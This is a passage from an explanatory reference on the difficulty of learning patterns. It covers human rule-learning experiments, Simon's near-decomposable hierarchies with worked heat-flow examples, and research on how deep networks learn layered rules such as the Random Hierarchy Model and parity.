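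Kendall and Oprea present these results as a challenge to the idea that patterns are complex because they have many variables. The theorem of Aragones and colleagues about searching for regressors explains why the task becomes intractable as variables are added, but people in this experiment failed more often than not with only two variables.

This is a good argument against equating difficulty with *n*, but a much weaker one against *k* and *d*, which varied a lot between the rules. The two-state instruct rule requires a person to look only at the latest input. The two-state switch rule combines the latest input with the previous output by exclusive-or, so neither is any use without the other. The success rates were 64% for the instruct rule and 22% for the switch rule.

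The researchers compared 14 measures of complexity to see which best predicted the success rates. One of the two best was the number of earlier inputs and outputs a person has to attend to, which is close to what this reference calls *k*. The other was the number of different situations a person has to distinguish, which is two for the simple instruct rule and four for the simple switch rule. Both had correlations of at least two thirds with success. Measures of how irregular the sequences looked did much worse, as did the mutual information between the inputs and the output. The number of internal states, which economists often use to measure complexity, also did poorly. The average success rate fell from 49% for rules with two states to 32% for rules with three, but success rates for rules with the same number of states differed by more than 50 points.

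Interaction order does not seem to add much difficulty beyond the number of relevant variables, at least for rules this small. One participant described the three-state instruct rule as giving *y* after two *b*'s in a row and *x* otherwise. This is an AND rule on the last two inputs and has main effects, but only 22% of people found it, the same share as found the exclusive-or rule.

The switch rule also shows how chunking can help. If every *a* changes the output, the output after 12 inputs depends on whether the number of *a*'s so far is odd or even, which is a parity of 12 variables. But the previous output summarises all the earlier inputs, so a person who thinks of using it has to combine only two variables, the previous output and the current input. Most participants did not discover this from 12 observations.

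People who found a rule often could not explain it. When asked to write it down for someone else, who would use the description to earn them money, they succeeded about 65% as often as they had at predicting. One participant who had just predicted correctly wrote, "you're on your own with this one." People can therefore make predictions from a theory they can't put into words, which makes the theory harder to check or to combine with what other people know.

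In a second version of the experiment, the first 12 observations fitted several rules. Among the participants who had clearly settled on one of them, more than two thirds chose the rule that required them to attend to the least, compared with less than a third if they had chosen at random. Any learner needs this kind of preference for simple rules, but the participants applied it without instructions and often could not describe the rule they had chosen.

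### Common mistakes with small data sets

People do better when the observations do not form a sequence. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) asked 230 students to study records of 11 imaginary machines, each with a red light, a blue light and a sound. Each record listed 27 trials. The students could take notes, and later had to use them to predict the sound from the two lights without seeing the record again.

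The students' predictions followed the best possible rule 61% of the time for the ten machines whose lights were informative. They predicted the sound correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 83% for the best rules. The experiment kept *n* at two lights and varied *k*. With reliable lights, students found the best rule for about 70% of the machines whose sound depended on both lights through an AND or an OR, and for 64% of those whose sound depended on one light while the other was unrelated to everything. Students therefore did not do visibly worse when a second variable was relevant. None of the machines used an exclusive-or, so each light had a main effect whenever both were relevant.

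The most common mistake was ignoring both lights, which happened in 26% of cases. These students could still have been right 62% of the time by always predicting the sound, but most switched between predicting it and not predicting it, apparently at random. This mistake was more common with the less reliable lights for nearly every type of machine.

The other mistake, in 13% of cases, was to use the lights in the wrong way. It was most common, at 28%, for machines in which the blue light tended to match the red light and the red light tended to match the sound. The blue light is then correlated with the sound but adds no information about it for someone who can see the red light. Many students used it anyway. This lowered their accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the lights were reliable, compared with 31 for those who ignored both lights.

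Some students understood such machines very well. When the researchers hid the red light, students who had previously ignored the blue light began to rely on it. Among students who had followed the best rule for all the relevant machines, the chance of predicting the sound was 85 percentage points higher with the blue light on than off. For machines in which the blue light was unrelated to anything, the difference was 4 points.

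The notes help to explain who succeeded. For the four machines with a single relevant light, Fréchette and colleagues sorted the notes by type and compared the results:

| Type of notes | Followed the best rule | Ignored the relevant light | Also used the irrelevant light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied out every trial | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Counted how often each combination occurred | 88% | 6% | 6% |
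| Described correlations in words | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Other | 30% | 44% | 26% |

Students who copied out every trial did much worse than those who counted, so having all the data at hand is not enough to do well. Counting divides the problem into a few small steps, one for each combination of lights, and no step involves more than a couple of numbers. But counting may not have caused the success, since students who were better at the task may also have chosen better ways to take notes.

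Individual students tended to repeat the same kind of mistake. Of those who ignored the relevant light when the lights were reliable, 67% did so again for the corresponding machine with less reliable lights. People with identical data can therefore disagree persistently and predictably, even with only two variables. Fréchette and colleagues also describe experiments by Charles and Kendall (2024) in which two groups given the same data made different choices because they heard different causal stories.

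The two experiments' success rates, 61% and 41%, are not directly comparable because the researchers defined success differently. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that Kendall and Oprea's task was harder because each output could depend on earlier ones. A person then has to decide how far back to look, which adds candidate variables even though the display has only two rows of letters.

### Farmers who overlooked a variable

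Outside the laboratory, people have to work out for themselves which variables to consider. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow new seaweed from cuttings called pods. According to Fréchette and colleagues, the farmers produced less than they could have because they did not recognise that pod size mattered. Pod size has a main effect on the harvest, so no interaction hid it, and the farmers had years of harvests to learn from. But people who never note pod size cannot connect it with the harvest, however many harvests they see.

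Hanna and colleagues ran trials with different pod sizes on the farmers' own plots. The farmers took part in the trials and had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary showing how yields had varied with pod size. This relationship was already in the trial results, but to find it the farmers would have had to suspect that pod size was worth comparing. With the summary, they only had to understand the effect of one variable.

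## Near-decomposability: systems made of weakly connected parts

People can keep only about four variables in mind at once, yet they have learned a great deal about cells, economies and other systems with thousands of variables. Simon explained this by arguing that most complex systems consist of groups of parts, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. A learner can then study one group at a time and mostly ignore the others.

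### Systems within systems

Simon calls a system a hierarchy if it is made up of subsystems that are themselves hierarchies, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses not to divide. The word doesn't imply that anyone is in charge. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, just as families make up villages. In social systems, he identifies the groups by who interacts with whom, not by who lives near whom.

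Simon explains why hierarchies are so common with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

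Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Simon compares them as follows:

1. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final), while Tempus must complete one.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and Hora about 5.
3. Tempus adds 1,000 parts without interruption about 43 times in a million attempts (0.99^1000). Hora adds ten without interruption about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.

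Simon multiplies 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. The true ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon counts each of Hora's attempts as five parts' worth of work, but a successful attempt takes ten parts. At one part a minute, Hora needs about 20 hours to make a watch, and Tempus needs 4.4 years, working without sleep.

Simon warns against taking the numbers seriously for biology, but he concludes more generally that of all the possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to evolve. This requires no designer, because random collisions can produce a stable group of atoms that lasts long enough to join other groups.

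The parable explains why complex things should have stable parts. Simon argues separately that those parts should interact weakly once they have joined, because strong bonds get used up inside each part. The atoms in a water molecule can't form any more covalent bonds, so water molecules attract one another only through weaker forces. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond. People have a similar limit, since each can carry on only one conversation at a time.

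Stable intermediate stages also make searching easier. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 positions each takes about 50 billion billion trials on average. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the average falls to about 500. A burglar can then set each dial separately, much as a learner can find relevant switches one at a time when they have main effects.

### The short run and the long run

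According to Simon, each subsystem in a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

He illustrates this with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures vary at first, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, although the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

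The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cells each. Heat flows between any two cells in proportion to their difference in temperature. The constant of proportionality, or coupling, is 1 per hour for cells in the same room and 0.01 for cells in different rooms:

| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A₂ | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
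| B₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature of the first cell changes at the rate

d*A*₁/d*t* = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + 0.01(*B*₁ − *A*₁) + 0.01(*B*₂ − *A*₁)

and the other three cells follow the same pattern. If we subtract the equation for *A*₂ from this one, the terms for room B cancel:

d(*A*₁ − *A*₂)/d*t* = −2.02(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

If we instead average the equations for each room, writing *a* and *b* for the average temperatures, we get

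d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = −0.04(*a* − *b*)

Differences within a room therefore shrink as e^(−2.02*t*), and the difference between the rooms shrinks as e^(−0.04*t*), about 50 times more slowly. Starting from four arbitrary temperatures, the cells change like this:

| Hours | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
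| 30 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

A prediction that ignores room B gives 25.7 and 24.3 degrees for room A after one hour, which is wrong by only about 0.3 degrees. After three hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building and predict its future.

In this example the averages follow their own equation exactly, because each cell has the same coupling to both cells in the other room. If instead only A₂ and B₁ touch, with a coupling of 0.04, the flow between the rooms depends on those two cells, not on the averages. But A₂ soon settles so close to its room's average that the difference hardly matters. The equation for the averages gives a decay rate of 0.04, and the true rate is 0.0392.

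Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, extended this result to linear systems with any number of groups. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, give a modern statement. Let a list of numbers describe the state of the system, and let one step of time multiply that list by a matrix. The matrix has a square block of large entries for each group, and small entries everywhere else. For any error ε that we are willing to accept, there is a time *T* such that, if the entries outside the blocks are small enough:

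- up to time *T*, we can treat those entries as zero and be wrong by less than ε;
- at all times, the group totals follow a much smaller matrix, with one row and one column per group, to within ε;
- after time *T*, each group's total is spread over its members in fixed proportions, so the totals are enough to reconstruct every variable to within ε.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to the internal structure of each group. If a group settles slowly internally, its links to other groups must be weaker for the approximation to stay accurate.

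Ando and Simon wanted to justify economists' habit of studying one market as if the rest of the economy did not change. Simon thought this was mostly safe, because the price of a commodity depends significantly on only a few other prices and quantities, plus some aggregates such as the general price level. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to nearly everything because consumers buy from most industries.

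### What a learner saves

A learner who studies 100 variables without knowing of any groups has 4,950 pairs to consider. If the variables form ten groups of ten, there are 450 pairs inside groups and 45 links between groups, or 495 in all. The saving is greater for larger combinations:

| Combinations of | 100 separate variables | Ten groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,320 |
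| 5 | 75 million | 2,772 |

Adding more levels of assemblies reduces the number of pairs further. A watch with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, but Hora's 111 assemblies have only 45 pairs each, for a total of 4,995.

The cells in the building interact in Simon's sense because they affect one another's temperature, but they don't interact in the statistical sense, since each cell's rate of change is a weighted sum of temperatures, which is an additive rule of order 1. The savings from near-decomposability come mainly from reducing *k*, the number of variables relevant to each outcome. It limits the interaction order *d* only because *d* can't exceed *k*. If a lamp follows the parity of some switches in a known group of ten, a person may still fail to see the pattern, but a computer has only 1,023 sets of switches to try.

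Near-decomposability also suits human memory. A room's average temperature is a good chunk, in the psychologists' sense, because after a few hours the temperature differences among the room's cubicles don't affect any other room. Someone who can think about only four variables can therefore still reason about a building with hundreds of cubicles.

### A few variables that screen off the rest

Wentworth (2021), in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, reaches a similar view by considering experiments. He imagines early scientists trying to learn what determines a sled's speed on a slope. As far as they know, billions of variables could matter, including the sled's weight, the phase of the moon and the footsteps of foxes in the woods. They standardise everything they can think of, and find that controlling about a dozen variables makes the sled reach the same speed every time.

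The result is relevant to real hills even though they are not standardised. The moon and the foxes kept changing from one run to the next while the speed stayed the same, so they make no difference once the dozen variables are fixed. If the speed still varies by 1%, everything else in the universe combined can account for only that 1%. Wentworth expresses this in terms of mutual information, saying that no other variable carries information about the speed given the dozen.

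Many of the other variables affect the sled, but only by changing one of the dozen. Rain slows or speeds a sled by wetting the slope, so someone who already knows how wet the slope is learns nothing more about the sled's speed from hearing that it rained. Wentworth makes the same point about biology, where changing one gene may measurably alter the level of most proteins in an organism, but each protein interacts directly with only a few others.

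He says this is because things act directly only on what is near them, and distant things usually affect each other only through their overall properties. A star affects a distant star mostly through its total mass, not through the movements of the gas inside it. This is Simon's second proposition in different words. In the building, the cells in room A affect room B almost entirely through room A's average temperature.

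Wentworth concludes that searching for sources of randomness is the most valuable kind of research. In his example, a biologist prepares yeast cultures in the same way, but they grow at very different rates. The biologist measures and controls one thing after another, and eventually finds that starting with cells of the same age removes most of the variation. Wentworth considers this more useful in the long run than adding a chemical to half the cultures and testing whether they grow faster.

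A reader's review on the same page objects that most medical research does test whether a single molecule or treatment helps with a single condition, even though everyone knows the condition depends on many other factors. This is a good objection, because a randomised trial estimates a treatment's main effect without anyone having to know what else matters, and doctors can use a treatment that helps on average. But if the treatment helps some patients and harms others, doctors need to know which variable separates the two groups. The case for Wentworth's kind of research is therefore strongest where interactions are large.

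Controlling variables can also mislead. Wentworth discusses variables that stay constant by accident, such as air pressure, which no early scientist would think to change. He argues that a variable that never changes in any laboratory probably seldom changes outside either. That argument doesn't cover variables that an experimenter holds constant on purpose. Suppose a lamp comes on only when switches A, B and C are all up, and an experimenter keeps A down. The lamp stays off in every trial, so B and C seem irrelevant.

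The search also depends on each newly controlled variable making the results a little more consistent. Under a parity rule, the results don't become more consistent until every relevant variable is controlled.

### Finding the groups

A learner benefits from groups only after finding them. In the building, visible walls mark the groups, but for most real systems, as Yang (2025) notes in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, the table of interactions does not come arranged in blocks. One hundred variables can be divided into ten groups of ten in about 6.5 × 10⁸⁵ ways.

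In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) judge a division into two groups by the share of all interaction that crosses between them. For the four cells, this share is 2% if we divide them by room and 99% if we group A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂. They point out that finding the division with the smallest share is infeasible except in very small problems, and that no fixed value counts as "nearly" separate.

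In practice, they avoid the exact calculation by using Ando and Simon's theory in reverse. They start the system in an uneven state, let it run, and group the variables whose values have become nearly equal. In the earlier table, two readings are near 24.2 and two are near 11.8 after three hours, so the rooms are obvious. But no two readings match at the start, and all four are within 0.3 degrees of one another after 100 hours, so a learner who looks too early or too late can miss the groups. The method also fails when members of a group don't move together, as with independent switches that jointly control a lamp through parity.

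Yang instead sorts the links by strength and builds the groups level by level, starting with the strongest links. In Yang's method, the cutoff between strong and weak links depends on knowledge of the subject and the accuracy the problem requires, so the learner has to know something about the system before dividing it.

A system may not divide neatly into groups. Ando and Simon's theorem assumes that every variable belongs to exactly one group, and that every group settles internally before any of them has much effect on the others. Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect such uniformity in large, varied networks. They assess one group at a time, using only its members' links. They imagine a walker who moves at random along the links, and calculate two numbers between 0 and 1: the chance that the walker is still in the group after a given time, and how independent the walker's position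 has become of the starting point. The group's severability is the average of the two. In a continuous-time version of this measure, a room in the four-cell building reaches its highest severability, 0.98, after about two hours.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a power grid, which consists of three copies of a smaller grid with a few connections between them. The method found the three copies. Replacing one copy with a single point hardly changed the simulated behaviour of the rest, even though the equations were nonlinear. When they replaced an arbitrary half of the grid instead, the simulation no longer matched the original. In a network of word associations, the groups were less clearly separated. The word "nature" belonged to five of them, and some words belonged to none.

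### When weak links matter

Weak links can matter simply because there are many of them. Suppose we add more two-cell rooms to the building and keep the coupling at 0.01 for every pair of cells in different rooms:

| Rooms | Decay rate within rooms | Decay rate between rooms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 21.98 | 20.00 | 1.1 |

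With a hundred rooms, the building no longer has a clear short run and long run, even though each link between rooms is still a hundred times weaker than a link inside a room. A system therefore stays nearly decomposable as variables are added only if the links between groups become weaker or most of them are missing. In a real building, each room borders only a few others. Simon's more general "empty world hypothesis" is that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, and that a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions.

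Thresholds are another problem. Suppose an alarm sounds if room B reaches 12 degrees. On its own, the room would settle at 11 degrees and the alarm would never sound. With the weak link to room A, it sounds after just under four hours. Someone who ignored the link would then be wrong about the temperature by only one degree, but would have failed to predict the alarm. A model that included the link would predict the alarm correctly using only the average temperature of each room, so this example counts against treating the rooms as independent, but not against summarising them.

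Ignoring weak influences is a bigger problem in chaotic systems, because small differences grow exponentially. If differences double every hour, ignoring an influence of 0.01 degrees causes an error of about 10 degrees after ten hours. The blog post *Simon on complexity* argues that this casts doubt on separating the influences of connected subsystems. It offers the Arab Spring of 2011 as an admittedly speculative example, in which a broken phone chain or one leader's defection might have decided whether a city rose up. Simon discussed chaos in the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, but did not abandon near-decomposability.

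Paul Cilliers makes a related criticism in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's article. He agrees that complex systems have a hierarchical structure, but calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are unimportant. He argues that these connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. He suggests thinking of complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable. This idea is hard to turn into a prediction, but it could mean that a weak link we can ignore when answering one question determines the answer to another, as with the alarm.

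### Groups that cut across one another

The philosopher William Wimsatt took up Simon's remark that someone who believes in reduction in principle may have to be a holist in practice. In *Complexity and Organization* (1974), he argued that philosophers had been too quick to dismiss the practical difficulties as uninteresting. One such difficulty is that different ways of dividing a system may produce parts whose boundaries don't match. An anatomist divides a body into organs, while a physiologist may divide it into processes such as digestion and the control of blood sugar. The pancreas takes part in both, and the control of blood sugar also involves the liver, muscles and brain.

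In a ten-by-ten grid of 100 variables, where any two in the same row or column have a coupling of 1, only 900 of the 4,950 pairs interact directly, so the list of interactions is still fairly short. But the slowest differences between variables decay at a rate of 10 and the fastest at a rate of 20. No row or column settles before the rest of the system, so a learner can't study any of them separately, even in the short run, as Simon's argument requires.

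Each variable in the grid still has only 18 direct neighbours, and the other 81 influence it only through them. Wentworth's condition is therefore weaker than Simon's. A learner can work out the direct causes of one variable even when the system has no separable parts, but predicting the whole system requires all 100 variables.

### Systems that might escape observation

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems. He claimed that they are nevertheless common in nature, and that systems whose parts are all linked about equally strongly are much rarer. He relied largely on examples from physics, chemistry, biology and social life.

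He also saw a reason to distrust such examples. If important systems exist that are complex but not hierarchical, he wrote, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". People may understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it may only look hierarchical because they fail to notice the parts that aren't. Wentworth's claim that a few variables usually suffice is open to the same doubt, because it rests on the successes of many scientific fields.

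The bias could be large. Suppose that only 20% of complex systems are nearly decomposable, and that scientists come to understand half of those but only 2% of the others. Then 86% of the systems they understand are nearly decomposable, and a survey of textbooks would suggest that most complex systems are. The systems they don't understand may not appear as unsolved problems, because people may attribute their effects to chance, as they might with the results of an undiscovered parity rule.

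Simon thought the watchmaker argument gave at least half the answer, because it provides a reason to expect hierarchies that doesn't depend on what people can understand. The argument is reasonable for molecules and organisms, which grew out of smaller stable pieces, but much weaker for systems like turbulent air, which no process assembles piece by piece. A better test would choose systems without regard to whether anyone understands them, then measure how strongly their parts interact.

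## Learning patterns that are built up in layers

The groups in Simon's theory affect one another only weakly. In a hierarchical rule, every variable can strongly affect the outcome, but each step combines only a few results from the layer below. Written language is roughly like this, since strokes form letters, letters form words and words form phrases.

### Eleven tables instead of one

Suppose a box has 100 switches in ten groups of ten. Each group has a circuit that turns the positions of its switches into one bit, and a final circuit turns the ten bits into the state of the lamp. A table for one circuit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, so the eleven tables that describe the whole box have 11,264 rows in total. A table for an arbitrary rule on 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The saving doesn't require a small *k* or *d*, because all 100 switches can be relevant and the interaction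 order can be 100.

The learner also needs fewer observations. If it finds eleven tables that fit 78,000 observations without a mistake, it can be 95% confident that they are wrong for fewer than 10% of new settings. Not knowing which switches belong together adds only about 2,000 observations, because specifying one of the 6.5 × 10⁸⁵ possible groupings takes 285 bits. These figures don't measure how long it takes to find tables that fit.

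Smaller steps can reduce the number of rows further. A rule that combines 100 switches two at a time has 99 steps with four rows each, or 396 rows in all. But each step must pass on a small summary, and for some rules one bit is not enough. To determine whether most of the 100 switches are up, the final circuit needs the count from each of the ten groups, a number from 0 to 10. Its table then has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, rows. Adding the groups to a running total one at a time replaces that table with nine tables of at most 1,001 rows each.

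### What depth saves

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) asked in *Why and When Can Deep* how large a neural network must be to represent such a rule. Their main example is a tree of functions on eight variables. Four functions take two variables each, two more take two of those results each, and a last one combines their outputs. They compared a shallow network, which has one hidden layer, with a deep network whose connections follow the same tree.

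If the functions have two bounded derivatives, the number of units needed for an error of at most ε is proportional to ε^(−*n*/2) for an arbitrary rule in a shallow network, and to (*n* − 1)/ε for a tree-shaped rule in the matching deep one. With ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, this gives:

| Variables | Shallow network, arbitrary rule | Deep network, tree-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
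| 20 | 10 billion | 190 |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 990 |

The figures for shallow networks are the best possible for arbitrary smooth rules, but a shallow network might do better on tree-shaped ones. Poggio and colleagues considered it natural to assume that the size it needs would still grow exponentially, and pointed to particular layered rules for which it does. But a sum of 100 variables is a tree of two-input additions, and a shallow network represents it easily. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) calls depth "a *mathematical necessity*" for representing layered rules efficiently. That is too strong, because some layered rules don't need it. As mentioned earlier, even a parity of 20 switches needs only 21 threshold units, 20 of which can form a single hidden layer.

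This property is now called compositional sparsity. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a rule as compositionally sparse if it consists of steps that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, essentially because a computer can do any such calculation with a moderate number of simple logic gates.

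The theorem makes the property less useful as an explanation. Almost all imaginable rules lack the property, but every rule that anyone could use in practice has it, including rules that nobody can find from data. Something else must explain why only some usable rules can be learned.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial source of layered data designed for studying learning. The model imitates how one thing can have many appearances. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives the example of a dog, which consists of a head and limbs. The head consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these parts can look different from one picture to the next.

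In its simplest version, the model produces an example as follows:

1. Pick one of *n*_c classes, such as "dog".
2. Replace the class with a pair of high-level features, chosen at random from the *m* pairs that the class allows.
3. Replace each feature with a pair of lower-level features, chosen at random from the *m* pairs that the feature allows.
4. Continue until there have been *L* rounds of replacement, counting step 2 as the first. The result is a string of 2^*L* symbols.

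Each permitted replacement is a production rule. The researchers draw these rules at random once and then keep them fixed. Pairs that can replace the same feature are synonyms, and no pair can stand for two different features, so the string always determines the class. The learner sees only strings and their classes, and has to predict the class of a new string.

Each string of *n* = 2^*L* symbols results from *n* − 1 choices among *m* options, so there are *n*_c·*m*^(*n*−1) possible strings. In experiments, deep networks needed only about *n*_c·*m*^*L* examples to bring their error below a tenth of that of random guessing. With eight classes, eight synonyms for each feature and eight different features at each level, the two formulas give:

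| Levels | Symbols per string | Possible strings | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 33,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 260,000 |

Each further level squares the number of possible strings but multiplies the examples needed by only eight.

Shallow networks did much worse. To predict well, they had to see a sizeable share of all possible strings, and the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible strings. The evidence comes from models with two levels, where the number of possible strings is still small, so the exponential growth in examples needed at greater depths is an extrapolation. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks failed in the same way when the researchers set up training so that the internal features hardly changed.

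### Recognising synonyms by their effects

The deep networks succeed because synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the class. Take a two-level model with two classes, three features P, Q and R, and four synonyms each:

- class 1 becomes PP, PQ, QR or RP
- class 2 becomes PR, QP, RQ or RR

The class is 1 in two thirds of cases when P comes first, half when Q does, and one third when R does. The learner never sees P, Q or R, only pairs of letters that stand for them. Suppose P can appear as ab, bd, ca or dd. Two thirds of the strings that begin with any one of these pairs then belong to class 1. A learner that counts classes for every opening pair will find three sets of pairs, with shares of about 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. It can treat each set as one symbol, which turns four letters into two symbols, and then learn the eight rules for the classes directly.

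These differences stand out from chance once the sample reaches *n*_c·*m*^*L* examples. In the three-level model with eight of everything, three choices among eight options determine the first pair of letters for a given class. That gives 512 ways to produce 64 possible pairs, or eight per pair on average. Because the production rules are random, the number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, and this variation is the signal that distinguishes the pairs. In a sample of 4,096 strings, each combination of a class and an opening pair occurs about eight times, so the observed frequencies also have a chance error of about 35%. With far fewer examples, the chance error is too large for the signal to be detected.

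Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks use synonyms by replacing pairs in a string with synonyms and measuring how much the network's internal activity changed. The activity stopped responding to these replacements at the same number of examples at which the network began to predict well. A method that explicitly sorts pairs into sets would need only √*n*_c·*m*^*L* examples, or about 1,400 instead of 4,096. The researchers left open whether ordinary training can match that.

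They also applied the formula to a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, it predicts between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, because the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses and the predicted range is wide.

Favero showed in 2025 that diffusion models, which generate new examples instead of classifying them, can learn such grammars from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Ren, Dandi and colleagues then proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) that a deep network can learn the random hierarchy model from about *m*^*L* examples, ignoring smaller factors. They train the network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input, and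 each layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols. Every level between a group and the class weakens the signal by a factor of √*m* and so multiplies the data needed by *m*, so the lowest layer needs the most examples. It remains a conjecture that shallow networks must fail.

### Parity is layered too

A parity of 100 switches fits into the eleven tables from the start of this section. Each group's table gives the parity of its ten switches, and the final circuit takes the parity of the ten results. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) instead writes a parity of *k* switches as a tree of two-input parities with about log₂ *k* layers. For 20 switches, the tree has 19 steps in five layers and needs 76 table rows, so parity is about as compact as a layered rule can be.

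But as with any parity, no partial result is correlated with the lamp, so nothing like the shares of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 shows which pairs belong together.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by building a version of their model in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. Parity is the special case with two classes, two features and two synonyms. They trained deep networks whose connections matched the tree, with two or three levels. The networks stayed close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, especially when there were more than two features per level.

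Relevant switches are much easier to detect in a layered rule made of majorities than in parity. Suppose 81 switches form 27 groups of three, each group passes on its majority, and three more layers of majorities combine the results to set the lamp. All 81 switches are relevant and the interaction order is 81, as it would be for parity. But each layer only halves the correlation, so every switch has a correlation of 1/16 with the lamp, and about 2,000 observations are enough to detect one of them. Adding a layer triples the number of switches but only quadruples the data needed.

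The learner can also detect the groups. The product of three switches in the same group also has a correlation with the lamp of 1/16 in absolute value, compared with at most 1/64 for any other three switches. Testing all 85,320 triples on about 9,000 observations would reveal roughly four fifths of the groups. Once the learner replaces a group with its majority, the correlation with the lamp rises to 1/8, so the next layer is easier to find. Under parity, all these correlations are zero until the last step.

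Layering therefore makes a rule compact to write down but not necessarily easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from cryptography, citing a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. It shows that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient method can learn every rule that a moderately sized circuit computes, whatever form the method's answer takes. The theorem covers the worst case, and Danhofer and colleagues stress that many kinds of layered rule are still easy to learn.

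### Guarantees that leave out the search

Huang and colleagues prove that a network can predict a compositionally sparse rule well from limited observations, even if it has far more adjustable numbers than observations. The guarantee applies to the network that fits the data best among those whose weights are not too large overall. It covers parity, because a parity can be written as a tree of two-input products, but it does not ensure that training will find the best-fitting network.

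The guarantee is also weak in practice. For a tree of two-input steps that change at a limited rate, halving the squared error takes 2^(6*L*+2) times as many observations, where *L* = log₂ *n* is the number of layers. With eight variables, this factor is about a million, whereas Stone's rate for an arbitrary rule that changes at a limited rate gives a factor of only 32. The new guarantee is still slightly worse than Stone's with 64 variables, but it is better with 128, where its factor is 2⁴⁴ and Stone's is 2⁶⁵. Earlier analyses of networks with fewer adjustable numbers than observations give a factor of only about four for any number of variables. Huang and colleagues say that their rates may not be the best possible, so the large factors are probably due more to the method of proof than to the difficulty of the problem.

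### Signals from the intermediate steps

Ren and colleagues present three conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for a network to learn a layered rule one layer at a time. The outcome must be correlated with the lower-level parts. The lower layers must not use those correlations to fit the higher-level part of the rule, because that would leave errors that later layers can't repair. And fitting the outcome must produce features that the next layer can use.

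Parity fails the first condition. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) similarly argues that depth helps only when each intermediate step in a hierarchy gives a detectable signal involving few variables at a time. This resembles the staircase rules described earlier, where each detectable term leads to the next.

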